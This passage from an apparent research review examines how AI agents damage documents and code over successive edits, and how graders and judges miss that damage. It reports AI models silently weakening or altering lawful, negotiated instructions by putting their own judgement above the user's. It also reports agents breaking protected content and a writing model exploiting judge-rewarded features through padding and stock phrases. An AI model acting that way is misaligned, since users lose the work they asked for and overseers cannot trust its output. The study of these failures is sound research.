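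- **Destroying structure.** An agent makes a PowerPoint table look right without correctly updating the underlying table, so the next person to edit it inherits the problem.

A judge who looked only at an image of the finished page could easily approve the spreadsheet and the PowerPoint table.

### Correct edits in damaged files

Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, come closer to testing what a judge of single edits would miss. Each of the 170 tasks in their benchmark, OfficeEditBench, specifies what has to change and what has to stay the same. In one, an agent must correct California's electricity total for January from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The agent has to update a workbook, a chart in a slide deck and the conclusions based on them, but leave the raw records and the figures for other states and months unchanged.

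Wu and Wu assessed three products in September 2026. Each number below is the number of tasks in which the product made every required change and left every protected part unchanged.

| Product | Easy (50 tasks) | Medium (70 tasks) | Hard (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 43 | 37 | 0 |
| Doubao | 29 | 35 | 0 |
| Codex, with a model labelled gpt-6-sol | 42 | 44 | 0 |

On the easy tasks, Codex made all 50 requested changes correctly but failed eight tasks. In each of those eight, a hidden worksheet had become visible. The fault is small, and the workbooks may have been usable, but someone who checked only the requested cells would have missed it.

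Codex made every required change in 49 of the medium tasks, but in 5 of those it also altered something it should have left alone. For WorkBuddy, it was 8 out of 45. So if a judge had checked only the required changes, roughly 10–18% of the files it approved would have had some other fault. A judge of single edits would probably miss more, because the required changes include updates to linked parts, such as the chart in the electricity example.

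Three of WorkBuddy's failures closely resemble the contract edits:

- A workbook showed the correct average, but it no longer updated when the source data changed. The person running the test reported that WorkBuddy had replaced the formula with a fixed number.
- A report's new rule counted a flight as late if the delay was 15 minutes or more. The summary and the timeline still listed a flight with a 15-minute delay as on time. This is edit A's problem, a changed definition that no longer fits the text that depends on it.
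- A payment deadline correctly became 30 days after acceptance, but the new wording dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice. Without that condition, the buyer could owe payment before receiving an invoice.

The zeros for the hard tasks are less informative than they look. Nearly all the outputs were valid files, and the average partial scores were between 44 and 51 out of 100. Neither Codex nor Doubao made every required change in any hard task, so damage to protected parts wasn't the only reason they failed. The checks may also be too strict. Codex failed the check on protected document text in all 49 of its valid hard outputs, which could mean that it damaged every document or that the check counts harmless differences as damage. Wu and Wu found that the checker rejected a chart in a medium task because the chart used the exact approved value and the reference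 answer was rounded.

Human graders haven't checked whether the rejected files were acceptable. The three products also worked under different conditions, and some of WorkBuddy's results include retries, so the table isn't a fair ranking. The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals, because anyone who reads the flight report can see that it contradicts itself.

### Results for newer models

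The models in DELEGATE-52 date from March 2026 or earlier, and performance was improving quickly. GPT 4o, from November 2024, finished at 14.7, while GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later, finished at 71.5. Today's best models would probably lose much less than 25%, but no one appears to have published a rerun.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) covers newer models but tests something different. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and measured how often the models weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate was 12.4%. For legal work, the two Claude models did it about 71% of the time and the others about 20%.

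These were single drafts, so the figures don't show how damage builds up. But they suggest that some damage has little to do with a model losing track of a long document. When AlShikh challenged Claude on 65 of these changes, it admitted in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. A model that quietly softens a negotiated term may produce a clause that reads as more balanced than the one the parties agreed, and a judge who sees only the clause might well prefer it.

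### Python and the question of cause

These studies support the claim that models damage documents. But none of them varied the reward a model was trained on, so they can't show whether feedback on single edits made the damage worse.

In DELEGATE-52, Python was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) kept at least 98% of the content after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, did so in only 11 of the 52 domains. Laban and colleagues connect the Python result to earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check their answers, which makes it easy to reward correct work. If that is the reason, models may have learned to preserve the kinds of content that programs could check during training.

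But code differs from recipes and fiction in other ways. Training data includes a great deal of it, and it tends to be more repetitive. In a separate analysis of GPT 5.2, repetitive documents of all kinds were damaged less, and documents written mostly in ordinary prose were damaged more. The benchmark can't separate these explanations. The gap between GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 is also hard to interpret, because the two models differ in much more than their rewards.

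The Python result also applies only to small documents. Each contained at most about 5,000 tokens, and the model was given the full text. A programmer who changes a function in a large codebase may have to find its callers among thousands of files.

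## Damage in codebases when each task is graded alone

Programmers keep tests alongside their code, and a grader can run them after every edit, including tests for files the edit didn't touch. A grader scoring a single coding task can therefore detect damage elsewhere in the codebase, unlike a judge who reads only one clause of a contract. How much damage the grader detects depends on which tests exist and which ones it runs.

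### Two sets of tests

SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, is the best-known example of this kind of grading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task comes from a real problem report that human programmers have since resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it writes a patch (a set of changes to the files). The grader runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch. The model gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

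In the invoice example, the request might be to raise an error for lookups of missing customers. The fail-to-pass test checks for that error. A pass-to-pass test might print an invoice for a missing customer and check for the words "unknown customer". A patch that changes only the lookup function would fail the invoice test and get no credit, even though nobody had read the invoice code. Without the invoice test, the same patch would get full marks.

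Pass-to-pass tests are therefore a partial check on the whole codebase. They cover some of the effects that a local reward omits, but only for the links between parts of the code that somebody thought to test.

Developers also train models on this grade. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the reward is 1 if the patch passes all the tests in both sets and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this the standard recipe and write it as a product:

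$$R(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} o_t(s)$$

Here $s$ is the codebase after the patch, and $o_t(s)$ is 1 if test $t$ passes and 0 if it fails. A single failure makes the product zero, so a patch that breaks one old test scores the same as one that ignores the request. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites DeepSWE as an agent trained with verified task completion as the only reward. This reward is a much broader signal than a programmer's decision to accept or reject a suggestion.

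*TDAD* (2026) points out that SWE-bench runs the pass-to-pass tests but doesn't show their results on its leaderboard. On the leaderboard, a model that solved the problem but broke something else looks the same as a model that never solved the problem.

### What the tests miss

SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the human programmers changed as part of their own fix, and these tend to be close to the problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu took 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened, and ran every test in each project. They found that 68 of the patches, or 7.8%, had broken something.

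One of them was a patch to Django, a framework for building websites, that changed how it encodes visitors' session data. The patch passed the tests in the files that SWE-bench runs, but a test in another file failed, apparently because Django's existing decoding function could no longer read the newly encoded data. This is the same kind of damage as in the invoice example, except that here a test that could catch it already existed.

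Even running every existing test misses some damage. Wang and colleagues had a language model write new tests to compare AI-generated patches with the human-written ones. Of the AI patches that had passed the existing tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the human versions. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong, 4 correct and 51 unclear. Half of the 22 had solved the reported problem but broken something else. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, was rejecting points with real coordinates because it mistook the coordinates for imaginary numbers. The patch switched off the check in the setting where this happened, so SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates too.

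The three tools that produced these patches are old, and current models may do less of this damage. But grading each task alone misses such damage whichever model causes it.

A large project's full set of tests can take a long time to run, which is one reason to run only some of them. *PerfAgent* (2026) records which code each test executes and runs only the tests that an edit could affect. This cut the number of tests by 47–99% across two benchmarks. The method can't detect damage to behaviour that no test covers.

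Models could write the missing tests themselves, but *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents check what a function should do and rarely check what should stay unchanged. In a case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), three agents repaired every test that an edit had broken, but none updated an outdated test that still passed. The wrong pointer that edit B leaves in a contract is just as easy to miss.

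### Tests that reject good patches

Tests can also fail patches that damage nothing. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem report never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

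The 138 tasks were unusually hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. OpenAI still stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models could recite some of the human fixes from memory. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of those tasks had the opposite fault, with tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and a review by AI agents with a human check put the figure at 4.1%.

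Most of these faults concern tests of the requested change, so they probably distort a model's success rate more than its rate of breaking existing behaviour. They matter more in studies of successive tasks, where later edits must still pass the tests for earlier requests.

### The same task on two histories

SWE-bench starts every task from code that humans wrote, but an agent that maintains a project often has to build on its own earlier patches, including any damage in them. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects later tasks. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, appeared in October 2026 and contains 100 sequences of three tasks each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects.

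An agent attempts the second and third tasks in each sequence twice. One attempt starts from the human developers' patches for the earlier tasks, and the other starts from the agent's own patches. The request, the model and the hidden tests are the same, and the agent has no memory of earlier sessions. If $Y^A$ is 1 when the agent succeeds on its own history and $Y^D$ is 1 when it succeeds on the developers' history, the cost of its own history is the average of

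$$\Delta = Y^A - Y^D$$

This design separates the difficulty of the task from the condition of the code, which a simple sequence of tasks can't do. An agent that fails the third task in a sequence may have faced a hard task or bad code. Pan and colleagues also replayed the developers' patches in order and confirmed that each one kept the tests from earlier tasks passing, except for a few whose behaviour the developers had deliberately changed, so all three tasks can be completed without breaking anything.

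The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when the code contained their own earlier changes (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and they did worse in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points the other way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

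The loss was 14.0 points when success also required all the tests from earlier tasks to pass. The table uses this stricter measure.

| Later tasks | Pairs | Success on developers' history | Success on agent's history | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
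| Same, and the new task isn't already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

About two-thirds of the later tasks began from code that already failed earlier tests, and these tasks account for the whole loss. Only 1.9% of them ended with all tests passing. That rate is low partly because of how it is measured, since the agent also had to repair an old fault that nobody had told it about. But agents also solved the new task 7.6 points less often on this code.

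When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. The last row leaves out 10 tasks that the agent's earlier patches had already solved by accident and 18 that the researchers couldn't check for such accidental solutions. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so a disadvantage of more than half a point for the agent's code is unlikely.

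A fault from one task can spread to the next. In one example, Claude Code, running on DeepSeek's model, had to add a function to the unidiff library that reads a set of changes from a piece of text. Its function dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent solved this correctly when it started from the developers' version of the code, but when it started from its own version, it found its earlier method, copied it and failed again.

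### Broken behaviour and poor style

These results suggest that code that doesn't work harms the next task far more than inelegant code does. It therefore makes sense for a reward to penalise failed tests, and a judge who marks code down for clumsy style may be focusing on something less important.

But a failed earlier test in SWE-Maintain doesn't always mean that an agent broke working code. The agents completed only about 43% of the first tasks, so most second tasks started from code in which the first request was unfinished or wrong. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid patch for the preceding task. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, some of which could be the `get_annotation` problem again. When Pan and colleagues looked only at cases where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, agents still solved the new task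 4.4 points less often.

Passing every test also doesn't guarantee sound code. In another of their examples, Claude Code had to update a scheduling library for a newer version of Python that had dropped a name the library used. The human developer defined the old name once for the whole file. The agent instead rewrote the code that used the name in the function it was working on. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history relied on the shared definition, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. A lawyer who deletes a definition because only one clause seems to need it causes the same problem for whoever drafts the next clause.

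Such cases were too rare to affect the average, perhaps because the sequences have only three tasks and half of the projects have fewer than 1,750 lines of Python. Poor structure may do more damage in a larger project after a year of edits.

Some evidence suggests that models' code has structural weaknesses. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared solutions by 20 models with human ones. Fifteen of the models scored better than the humans on surface conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 scored worse on an index of maintainability that penalises tangled logic. Feedback on small pieces of code might produce this pattern, because a judge who reads one function would notice neat formatting first. But the index is only a proxy, and in SWE-Maintain none of six structural measures, including the complexity of the changed code, predicted when an agent's earlier patch would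 hinder the next task.

### Longer runs of changes

SWE-CI, from March 2026, follows agents through up to 20 rounds of changes to one project. Its 100 tasks each pair an old version of a project with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. In each round, one agent, the architect, studies the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, edits the code to meet them, and the tests run again before the next round.

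The score after each round, called the *normalized change*, depends on how many tests the code passes. Let $p$ be that number for the current code, $p_{\text{old}}$ for the old version and $p_{\text{human}}$ for the later human version. If the agent has gained tests or stayed level, the score is its share of the possible gain:

$$a = \frac{p - p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{old}}}$$

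If it has lost tests, the score is negative and measures the loss against what worked at the start:

$$a = -\,\frac{p_{\text{old}} - p}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose the old version passes 80 tests and the human version passes 100. An agent that reaches 90 scores 0.5, because it has closed half the gap. An agent that falls to 76 scores −0.05, because it has lost a twentieth of what worked. The final EvoScore is a weighted average of the scores $a_1, \dots, a_N$ from all $N$ rounds:

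$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

Values of $\gamma$ above 1 give more weight to later rounds, so early shortcuts that cause trouble later lower the score.

The EvoScore covers the whole codebase, but it can still hide damage because it counts only the net number of passing tests. In the same example, a patch that fixes ten tests and breaks four scores 0.3, the same as a patch that fixes six and breaks none. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent completes every round without a regression, meaning a test that used to pass and now fails. Most of the 20 models did so in fewer than 25% of tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to half to show a general trend.

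These regression figures are probably worse than they would be in ordinary use, because SWE-CI's instructions forbid the programmer agent from running any tests. Programmers and most coding agents run tests regularly as they work.

Newer models with full access to a test runner still break code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests each, from 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, with the code as the previous request left it. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over eight attempts at each chain.

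| Model | Final code passes every test | Every request right first time, nothing broken | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

Unlike the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain, these regressions are all failures of tests that had passed before. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases that Cuadron and Gupta examined, the agent had broken a feature it had added earlier in the chain. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to extend a feature and searched the project's history for anything it needed to preserve. It found that the feature was only one commit old, concluded that there was nothing to protect and redesigned it. GPT-5.6 had written that commit itself, in a conversation it could no longer see, and the redesign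 caused two tests for the earlier request to fail.

The results also bear on the earlier calculation of how small risks build up over many edits. In chains with no errors so far, Claude Opus 5.5 fails the request or breaks something on about 2.8% of requests. If that risk were constant, about 57% of chains ($0.972^{20}$) would stay error-free over 20 requests. In the first set of attempts, 55.7% did. The predictions for the other nine models were equally close, so a constant risk per edit describes this kind of work well, at least up to the first mistake.

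Later requests are more likely to fail when they build on code with an undetected mistake. Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests on such code and on the developers' code. The models failed 22–29% of requests on the faulty code and 6–14% on the developers' code, although for one model the difference could have been chance. Agent-written code that passed all the hidden tests was nearly as good a base as human code, with an average loss of one point. This agrees with SWE-Maintain, which used different projects and weaker models.

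The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed their request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Feedback on a single request can also cause new damage. When agents learned only that a request had failed and got one chance to repair it, they generally completed more chains, but the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

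Models that complete more tasks don't always break fewer existing tests. In *TensorBench* (2026), which uses a single software framework, each version of OpenAI's Codex completed more tasks than the one before, but the share of patches that broke at least one existing test rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in 5.5. For Claude, the share fell from 27.1% in version 4.6 to 16.1% in 4.7. The same patch can also fix one thing and break another. In *RepoClean* (2026), where agents remove obsolete code, 115 runs broke test files that had passed, and 72 of those runs also repaired a file that had failed.

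### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, look for more than passing tests. In a review from March 2026, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) examined 296 patches by AI agents without being told who had written them. Most of these patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also examined 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them.

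That 68% became the baseline. For example, if a model's patches would win approval on 24.5% of tasks, its adjusted score is 24.5/68, or 36%. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 points below the automatic test scores, and the unadjusted scores were about 35 points below.

The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or being poorly written, for instance if it was too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Of these, only breaking other code is the kind of damage that feedback on single edits misses. The 24 points combine all three reasons, so they don't measure how often agents break other parts of a project.

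The review also has limits that could make its figure too high or too low. The maintainers couldn't run the tests, so they might have missed a fault in a distant file. Agents had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after criticism. The organisers therefore don't claim that the review reveals a basic limit on what agents can do. The models are also old, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and all came out before October 2025.

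However, regressions matter to maintainers in ordinary work. *TDAD* cites a study of 33,000 pull requests by agents in which regressions and failed automatic checks were among the most common reasons for rejection.

### Training on a project's tests

The all-or-nothing reward penalises any regression that the tests detect, but it gives a model little to learn from on hard tasks. If all eight attempts at a task fail, they all score zero, however close each came to passing. One alternative is to reward the fraction of tests that pass.

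Scoring a model by its pass rate works badly because most of a project's tests are pass-to-pass tests. If a task has 95 of them and 5 fail-to-pass tests, a model that does nothing scores 0.95, while one that makes every requested change but breaks eight old tests scores 0.92. Xu and colleagues point out that this can discourage a model from making changes at all, much as Cursor's Composer once learned to ask questions instead of editing. When they trained a model on the pass rate, its performance collapsed.

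CodeLift groups tests by which patches pass them and gives more weight to groups that more kinds of patch fail. Tests that every patch passes get no weight, so a pass-to-pass test doesn't count until some patch breaks it.

Three patches for the invoice task illustrate the effect. One adds the error and keeps invoices working, one adds the error and breaks invoices, and one changes nothing. Suppose one test covers the error, one covers the invoice, and 98 others always pass.

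| Patch | All tests must pass | Fraction of tests passed | CodeLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the error, invoices work | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Adds the error, invoices break | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

CodeLift penalizes the broken invoice far more than the pass rate does, but it still gives the damaging patch some credit, while the all-or-nothing reward gives it none. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues' model solved 26.0% of tasks at the start, 34.6% after training on the all-or-nothing reward and 38.3% after training with CodeLift. These scores count only completed tasks, so they don't show whether partial credit led to more regressions on the tasks that the model failed.

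*WEAVE* (2026) handles the trade-off more directly. Its reward adds up several measures of progress and subtracts a separate penalty for tests that used to pass and now fail. A developer can then choose how heavily to penalize a regression relative to an unfinished request.

All of these rewards count regressions in some way, so comparing them can't show what happens when training ignores damage elsewhere in the codebase. Researchers could study this fairly easily with repository tests. They could train one copy of a model on fail-to-pass tests alone and another on both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, then count how many previously passing tests each copy breaks in projects neither has seen.

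## Judges who read the whole document

The simplest remedy is to show the judge the complete document after each edit. The judge can then check the links that a local reward omits. But this improves the score only if the judge notices the damage and deducts enough for it. The best evidence on this comes from machine translation, where an article can be inconsistent even when every sentence is acceptable.

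### Single sentences and complete articles

By 2018, one research group had reported that machine translation of Chinese news into English was as good as professional human translation. The group's raters had judged single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether raters would reach the same conclusion if they saw whole articles. Professional translators chose between a human and a machine translation, either of a single sentence or of an article, and the articles averaged eight sentences. Four translators judged the meaning with the Chinese text beside them, and four judged only the quality of the English.

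Translators who judged meaning preferred the machine translation for 50% of the sentences but 37% of the articles. Excluding ties, they preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 comparisons between sentences and 104 of 178 between articles. For quality of English, preference for the machine translation fell from 32% for sentences to 22% for articles.

In an article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only one of these sentences might well accept the name in it. Edit C introduces the same kind of fault by replacing "Losses" with "damages".

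The gain was probably larger than a contract editor should expect. The machine had translated each sentence separately, so some inconsistency was almost inevitable, and a reader can keep eight sentences in mind far more easily than 60 clauses.

### Scrambled documents with the same score

Translation researchers later began to show raters the full document, but still asked for a score for each segment (a sentence or paragraph). The document's score is the average:

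$$E(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the score for segment $k$ out of 100. If two segments don't fit together, a rater can only show this by lowering the score of one or both.

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether raters notice inconsistencies between passages. They assembled scrambled documents from segments by different translation systems, so that terms, names and levels of politeness could change from one passage to the next. Ten professional translators gave 18,420 ratings of English texts translated into Korean. Coherent documents scored 86.11 on average and scrambled ones 86.93. Raters marked about the same number of errors in both, 2.31 and 2.37 per segment, and the marks didn't cluster where the segments met. Fourteen automatic metrics, including some that use the full document, also ranked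 the translation systems in the same order on both kinds of document.

But readers could tell coherent passages from scrambled ones when asked to compare them. Three raters saw matched passages, one of each kind, and had to choose the one that read like the work of a single consistent translator. They chose the coherent passage in 87.3% of trials.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the rating procedure is at fault, because raters have nowhere to record a lack of consistency. The raters may also not have looked for inconsistency until the second test put two versions side by side. In either case, a reward built from such ratings is likely to miss inconsistency. The experiment covers one pair of languages and one kind of damage, and the scrambled documents kept every segment in its original place. An earlier paper, *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* (Kim, 2025), likewise found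 that context is everywhere in translation but that not all of it affects raters' decisions.

### Reading time and code review

Giving people more text doesn't necessarily make them read more carefully. In the Korean experiment, raters spent 76 seconds on a segment shown alone and 61 seconds on one shown in a coherent document.

Raters seem to find more errors when they spend more time. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared its own raters with those in a standard evaluation campaign. Its raters spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each segment and marked 4.66 errors, while the standard raters spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. Some of the difference came from expertise. A third group, better qualified than the standard raters but using nearly the same procedure, spent 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors. At these rates, 60 segments would take the standard raters 34 minutes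 and the paper's own raters more than six hours.

Code reviewers face a similar problem. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes how popular review tools such as Gerrit and GitHub display a change as a diff, with the old and new code side by side. In the invoice example, a diff of the lookup function would show a sensible change and none of the invoice code. A reviewer would have little reason to open the invoice file unless they already suspected a problem.

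*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that reviewers with greater working memory tend to be better at finding defects spread over several places. It also reports evidence that people review large, complex changes less well. In a controlled experiment described in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), some reviewers received a request that mixed unrelated changes, and others received the same changes separated. The second group opened more of the related code. A small edit may therefore make it easier to check the surrounding code, if the reviewer has access to it and time to look. These findings don't show how many more defects a reviewer would catch with the whole codebase open than with the changed lines alone.

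### Model judges and long texts

Extra text can distract a model judge, but it can also supply evidence the judge needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) classified 49 kinds of defect by where the evidence for them lies, and compared how many a judge found with and without the source document. When the evidence was entirely outside the judged text, seeing the source raised the share of defects found by 21 percentage points on average. When the evidence was entirely inside, the share fell by 10 points. So seeing the full contract should help a judge check whether clause 14.3 fits the definition in 1.1, but might make it slightly worse at checking the clause's grammar.

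Long-RewardBench, from October 2025, tests whether judges can use long texts. Each item contains a question, a text of up to 128,000 tokens and several answers, and the judge must pick the better of two answers or rank three or four. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) first tested four open models. On questions about a single document, one model was right nearly 100% of the time when the text was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing.

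The table gives the percentage of correct choices between two answers. Random guessing would score about 50%, so scores far below that point to a problem other than poor understanding. The models often failed to answer in the required format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. The decline is less uniform on the full benchmark, which covers more tasks.

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
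|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after LongRM training | 60.3 | 55.5 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

Greater length is unlikely to make a text easier to judge, so the longest items probably contain easier choices. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show a large benefit from training.

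That training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut a long text down to the chunks that matter for the question and had a strong model judge the answers from those chunks. They then restored the discarded text and trained the small model to reach the same verdict from the full text. In the second, they trained it to prefer explanations that agree with their verdicts. The training raised four models' average scores across all tasks by 5 to 16 points, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a benchmark of short texts from 81.5 to 78.1.

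Tang and colleagues also used a trained judge to choose between two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, then trained a model on the answers it chose. The model improved on a separate benchmark of long-text tasks. Using a judge designed for short texts in the same way produced no improvement. This is evidence that a judge's reading ability can carry over to the model it trains. But the tasks mostly involved answering questions about a text, and nobody measured damage from edits.

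### When both results look right

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, January 2026) is closer to the problem of hidden damage. It tests judges on the running notes, called memory, that a model keeps while reading a long text in pieces. The judge sees the original text of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and two sets of notes with their results, and picks the better set. Some tasks involve writing a long text step by step, where each part must follow the instructions. Of the 13 judges tested on 2,400 items, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, with 74.75%.

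The judges were fairly consistent when one set of notes led to a wrong answer. But when both answers were right and only the quality of the notes differed, judges tended to prefer whichever came first, and swapping the order could change their verdict. Contract edits are often like the second case. Two versions of edit B can both contain an excellent new clause 9.3 and differ only in whether someone corrected a digit in clause 9.2.

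Most of the judges examined more closely became less consistent once the text exceeded 32,000 tokens. More detailed instructions improved accuracy only until the judge saw about a quarter of the constraints that the text had to satisfy. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off or fell. A contract with dozens of defined terms and cross-references imposes many constraints at once.

Both benchmarks predate the current models, and judges were improving quickly. On MemoryRewardBench, Qwen3-4B scored 52.42%, while the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.17%. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to today's best judges, but those judges may well still struggle with faults that leave the result looking right. A newer model judge in DELEGATE-52 also gave high ratings to damaged documents that resembled the originals.

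### Whole-text rewards for writing

Researchers already train writing models on scores for complete texts. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, combined three scores. The first gives full marks when the text is a suitable length, for example 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. The second comes from a reward model that learned from human preferences about fluency, coherence and helpfulness. The third checks the format and penalises repetition. After rescaling each score within a group of texts written for the same prompt, the training averages them:

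$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\big)$$

The finished model beat much larger ones on writing benchmarks, but the researchers say the writing score doesn't measure detailed factual accuracy. They also found the model exploiting superficial features that the judge rewarded despite reading every word. The model opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", repeated passages with slight rewording to reach the required length, and used impressive vocabulary where the meaning didn't need it.

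A wrong clause number wouldn't change the first or third score, so only the writing score could penalise it. The repetition penalty might even do harm in a contract, where two indemnities may use nearly identical wording on purpose.

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the model's text with a reference text. A model judge awards 1 if the model's text is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. Once the model beats a reference, training replaces that reference with a stronger one. The judge tends to favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers always put the model's text second, which makes it harder for the model to win. The judge's agreement with human judges was 0.75. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on three writing benchmarks from 82.2 to 84.5. It also improved the model's reasoning about long inputs, although the training prompts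 were short. Rewarding whole texts may therefore encourage some of the reading that careful editing needs.

A comparison with three possible results discards most of the detail. If the new contract is clearly better written than the reference, it gets a reward of 1 with or without the wrong pointer in clause 9.2. The pointer affects the reward only when the two texts are so close that it changes the result.

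Some whole-document judges exclude errors in words and numbers by design. In *DOCREWARD*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on page images of documents averaging 3.2 pages. The documents in each training pair had the same text and differed only in structure and style, such as headings, spacing and fonts. The model agreed with human choices 82.3% of the time, well ahead of GPT-5. That makes it a good judge of layout, but its training gave it no reason to lower a score for a wrong word or number.

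All three projects dealt with new or reformatted documents, and none counted the links that broke when a model edited an existing one.

### Why one wrong clause number hardly changes a score

Suppose a judge scores each of 60 clauses out of 100 and takes the average. After edit B, the judge notices that clause 9.2 refers to the notice clause and cuts its score by 30 points. The contract's average falls by only half a point:

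$$\frac{30}{60} = 0.5$$

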